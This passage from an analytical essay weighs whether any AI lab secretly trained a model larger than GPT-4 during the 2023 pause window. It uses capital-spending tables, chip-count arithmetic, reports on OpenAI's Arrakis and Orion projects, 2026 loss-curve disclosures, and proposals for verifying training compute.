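| Q3 2022 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 39.3 |
| Q4 2022 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 9.0 | 39.4 |
| Q1 2023 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 33.9 |
| Q2 2023 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 33.4 |
| Q3 2023 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 36.9 |
| Q4 2023 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 42.9 |
| Q1 2024 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 6.4 | 44.3 |
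| Q2 2024 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 52.9 |
| Q3 2024 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 8.3 | 58.9 |
| Q4 2024 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 27.8 | 14.4 | 72.3 |

Struta (2024) gives the same total for the third quarter of 2024. Other sources give higher annual figures because they also count equipment acquired through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Platformonomics, for example, puts the four companies' spending at $155 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2024.

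Total spending fell by 14% between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, and stayed at about the lower level until the summer. But the letter appeared only nine days before the end of March, so it cannot have caused the first and larger part of the fall.

The companies gave other reasons. On 1 February, seven weeks before the letter, Meta cut its spending forecast for the year, saying that it was moving to a cheaper data-centre design that would suit both AI and other work. It cut the forecast again in July, during the window, saying that it had saved money on non-AI servers and that late deliveries would push some costs into 2024. Amazon attributed its decline to lower spending on warehouses and deliveries, and said that it was putting more money into generative AI. But spending on its cloud business also fell in 2023, for the first time, to $24.8 billion. According to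 Platformonomics, Amazon was still absorbing what it had built during the pandemic and had trouble expanding its AI capacity.

By contrast, capital spending by Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, rose by a third between the first and second quarters of 2023 and rose again in the third. The four companies' combined spending then rose in each of the four quarters when a decision made in the window would most likely have shown up.

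Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 72% a year to the spending of these four companies and Oracle. The fit starts in the second quarter of 2023, the low point in the table, so it can't show whether spending slowed during the window. Not all of the spending is for AI, or even for computers. Across a wider group of internet companies, computing equipment, networks and software made up 48% of spending in 2022 and 60% in 2024, according to *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24*.

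### One run among the totals

Even perfect sales and spending figures would reveal little about a single training run, because a run the size of GPT-4's needs so few chips. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ over 90 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 7,000 H100s could do in that time.

A training run on 7,000 H100s would have used a little over 2% of Omdia's estimate of H100 shipments in the second quarter of 2023, or nearly 5% of Epoch AI's lower estimate. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for that quarter spans about 51,000 chips, enough for seven such runs at once. The 7,000 chips would have cost roughly $215 million, or 0.6% of what the four companies spent that quarter.

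Companies also use these chips for purposes other than training frontier models. Omdia attributed 40% of Nvidia's 2023 data-centre GPU revenue to inference, the running of finished models for users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the kingmaker says analyst firm Omdia*. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went mostly on experiments and on runs that did not lead directly to a product.

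The split in 2023 may have been different, but if it was even roughly similar, OpenAI could have paused its largest training run for six months, let its researchers use the chips, and still bought as many new ones as before.

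## How large a training run could have gone unseen

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, like its wider database, covers only publicly known models. To build the list, Epoch AI checked recent releases from leading labs, high scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It reviewed the releases of seven companies it knew had enough hardware, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and looked more briefly at others. To catch large models from lesser-known labs, it searched for scores at least as high as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

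Failed runs and models that a lab keeps for its own use produce no release, leaderboard score or downloads. An unreleased model can still get onto Epoch AI's list if its developer talks about it. Epoch AI includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only because Meta disclosed it, and notes that Meta was still training it.

The list has 33 models. Epoch AI believes another 22 fell below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not confidently rule them out, either because the margin of error crosses that threshold or because the developer published too little for an estimate. Epoch AI knows that all of these models exist, so the counts don't show how many runs are unknown outside the labs.

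Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that the largest models of any period are probably public, while smaller ones may not be. This is plausible for models that work, because a lab that has spent tens of millions of dollars on one usually wants to sell it, but less convincing for models that disappoint.

### OpenAI's denials and the Arrakis model

OpenAI had the means to train another large model in 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Sam Altman said in April that the company had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. Training therefore ended in about September 2022, and OpenAI could have used the same chips for something else long before the letter appeared.

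Altman repeatedly denied that this other work was GPT-5. He first did so in April, in response to the letter. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, which extended well past the end of the window. In June he said that the company was "nowhere close to it" and could not yet start concrete work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

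In November 2023, Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-5, code-named Orion, had been in the works for more than 18 months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. That puts the start no later than June 2023, inside the window. This need not contradict Altman, since "in the works" could mean design and small experiments. The Journal also reported at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting months, but PYMNTS gives neither their dates nor their size.

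A lab can decide what to call a model after training it, so a denial about GPT-5 is weak evidence of what else the lab was training. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5 but released it as GPT-4.5 after the improvement proved too small.

OpenAI was training another model, called Arrakis. According to The Information, OpenAI began work on it in late 2022 and had scrapped the launch by mid-2023 because the model ran less efficiently than expected. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* adds, from the same report, that training began in the spring. The team soon saw that performance was poor and spent a month on changes before OpenAI's leaders ended the project. Some of this training very probably fell within the window, and it may have been under way when Altman spoke in April.

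Neither account gives a figure for Arrakis's training compute. OpenAI wanted it to match GPT-4 at a lower running cost by using only part of the network for each input. Such a model could still take a lot of compute to train, because a developer can train a small model on a great deal of text. If OpenAI had given the whole GPT-4 cluster to Arrakis for the 100 days from 22 March to the end of June, at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 1.3 times the estimate for GPT-4. A run that went wrong early probably used much less.

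Arrakis therefore probably did not breach the letter, which concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4. But it shows that a prominent lab could train and abandon a model meant to equal GPT-4 without announcing it. The Information reported the project on 17 October, citing people with knowledge of it, according to Meyer's *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (2023). That was 25 days after the window had closed.

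### The limit set by hardware

Even a lab that told nobody about a run needed chips for it. The table gives the number required for a run of 90 days at 40% utilisation, with 16-bit arithmetic:

| Size of run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | A100s | Google TPUv4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7,000 | 22,000 | 25,000 |
| Equal to Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 52,000 | 58,000 |
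| Five times GPT-4 | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 34,000 | 108,000 | 123,000 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 68,000 | 216,000 | 246,000 |

No publicly described Nvidia cluster in mid-2023 came close to the 68,000 H100s in the bottom row. OpenAI's 25,000 A100s were equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Inflection announced in June that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, one of the largest then planned, and it trained Inflection-2 that year on 5,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's count, 68,000 was nearly half of all the H100s Nvidia sold in the second quarter. A lab would also have had to install them by 24 June to finish a 90-day run inside the window.

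A lab could have reduced the number of chips it needed by using 8-bit arithmetic, as Inflection did for Inflection-2. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, so a run with ten times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 34,000 chips at the same utilisation. That is still about 50% more than Inflection was planning.

Google is harder to rule out by counting chips. The roughly 250,000 TPUv4s it had received by the end of June would have been just enough for a run ten times the size of GPT-4's. But such a run is very unlikely, because Google would have had to put almost all of these chips, spread over many data centres, on a single job while also developing Gemini and running its other services.

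Much smaller runs would have been easy to hide. If OpenAI had run its GPT-4 cluster for all 184 days of the window at 40% utilisation, it could have performed 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as Epoch AI estimates for Gemini Ultra. This would have required no new chips, so the run would not have shown up in Nvidia's sales or Microsoft's capital spending. A lab that somehow had 22,000 H100s running by late June could have performed 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a little over three times as many as GPT-4 used.

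A hidden run using two to three times GPT-4's compute is therefore possible, but one using ten times as much is very hard to believe. A run using five times as much is doubtful. Microsoft probably bought enough H100s for it over the whole of 2023, but the run would have needed 34,000 of them working together by midsummer.

These limits cover only operations performed during the six months. The letter asked labs not to train such systems during that time, so a run that began in September 2023 and continued into 2024 would also have broken its terms, and it could have exceeded these limits. It would have gone unseen only if it failed or the lab kept the resulting model internal.

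### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Three years later, two of the labs published figures that outsiders had lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-4o about 0.90. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, on a geometric average.

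None of these three points clearly belongs to a model trained in the window. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 months before the window opened, and it released GPT-4o in May 2024, nearly eight months after the window closed. If OpenAI again waited six months between training and release, and the run again took about 95 days, it trained GPT-4o from about August to November 2023, partly inside the window. If it waited only three months, the whole run came after the window. The only unreleased model on the chart is a recent one, so the chart has no data on Arrakis.

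The release dates would be a problem even with more data points. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plot the models by release date and find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, loss falls by 0.011 in six months, which is about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. To detect a six-month stop, researchers would have to measure a change that small and know when each model was trained, not just when it was released.

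Loss also cannot be converted directly into compute, because a lab can lower it with better training methods or better data while using the same number of operations. Raschka said he would still love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 1.8 times the compute of GPT-4, yet GPT-4o's loss is hardly lower. The estimate may be too high, or the comparison may be distorted because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between the two models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change.

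The flat stretch in OpenAI's curve lasted far too long to be the result of a six-month pause. Thezvi finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. More likely, larger runs went badly. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before its improvement in early 2026. This fits the reports about Orion, and it would mean that OpenAI used a good deal of compute on runs that are missing from a chart of successful models.

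Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It begins with Claude 1, which Anthropic released just before the letter. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. The curve therefore cannot show whether an Anthropic model was ahead of GPT-4. The Anthropic models most likely to have been trained in the window are Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, and Epoch AI estimates that both used less compute than GPT-4.

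A statement the same day from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, is a more useful check on outside estimates because it is about compute itself. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less, and that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. The 10²⁶ figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

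In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes training-compute estimates, recalled guessing about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. If the statement covers the later models in that series, as Nesov thinks likely, the guess was at least three times too high. Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 now looks high too, although Anthropic released that model in 2025 and McCandlish was speaking only of 2026.

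If Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra were too high by the same factor of three, the true figure would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the estimate for GPT-4. But McCandlish has no access to other developers' figures and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. The estimate for Ultra also draws on details of Google's hardware, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error.

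### What a verifiable pause would have required

During the window, no law required a lab to report a training run. The first US rule came in an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, five weeks after the window closed. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and about any single-site cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

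Even if the order had been in force in March 2023, its main thresholds would have been too high to verify the pause. The threshold for models, 10²⁶ FLOP, was nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4 and twice the estimate for Gemini Ultra. The threshold for clusters equaled the 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s, or thirteen times that of OpenAI's GPT-4 cluster. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, which came out a month after the order was revoked.

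The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model trained with more compute than that poses "systemic risks", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra would both have exceeded it, by Epoch AI's estimates. But this requirement took effect only in August 2025 and applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a lab might never have to report a run like Arrakis. Anthropic has also recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that a limit of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models.

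All these rules depend on companies reporting truthfully. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check their reports in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper posted two days before the letter. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights held in its memory. The lab would keep enough information about its training runs to show an inspector how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster outside the system.

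Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of chips. Suppose a lab had used 7,000 of the roughly 151,000 H100s sold in the second quarter of 2023 for a forbidden run the size of GPT-4's. An inspector who checked 64 of the 151,000 at random would have had a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 7,000. Recognising the run would then depend on the records, and Shavit listed the method for verifying them among the technical problems still to be solved. Such a system could not have been ready for a pause that was supposed to begin immediately.

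Monitoring compute would also become less effective as training methods improved. BackslashN called McCandlish's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on it, because a lab that needs fewer chips is harder to find. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest 2026 models would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods. That is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and would occupy some 34,000 H100s for 90 days.
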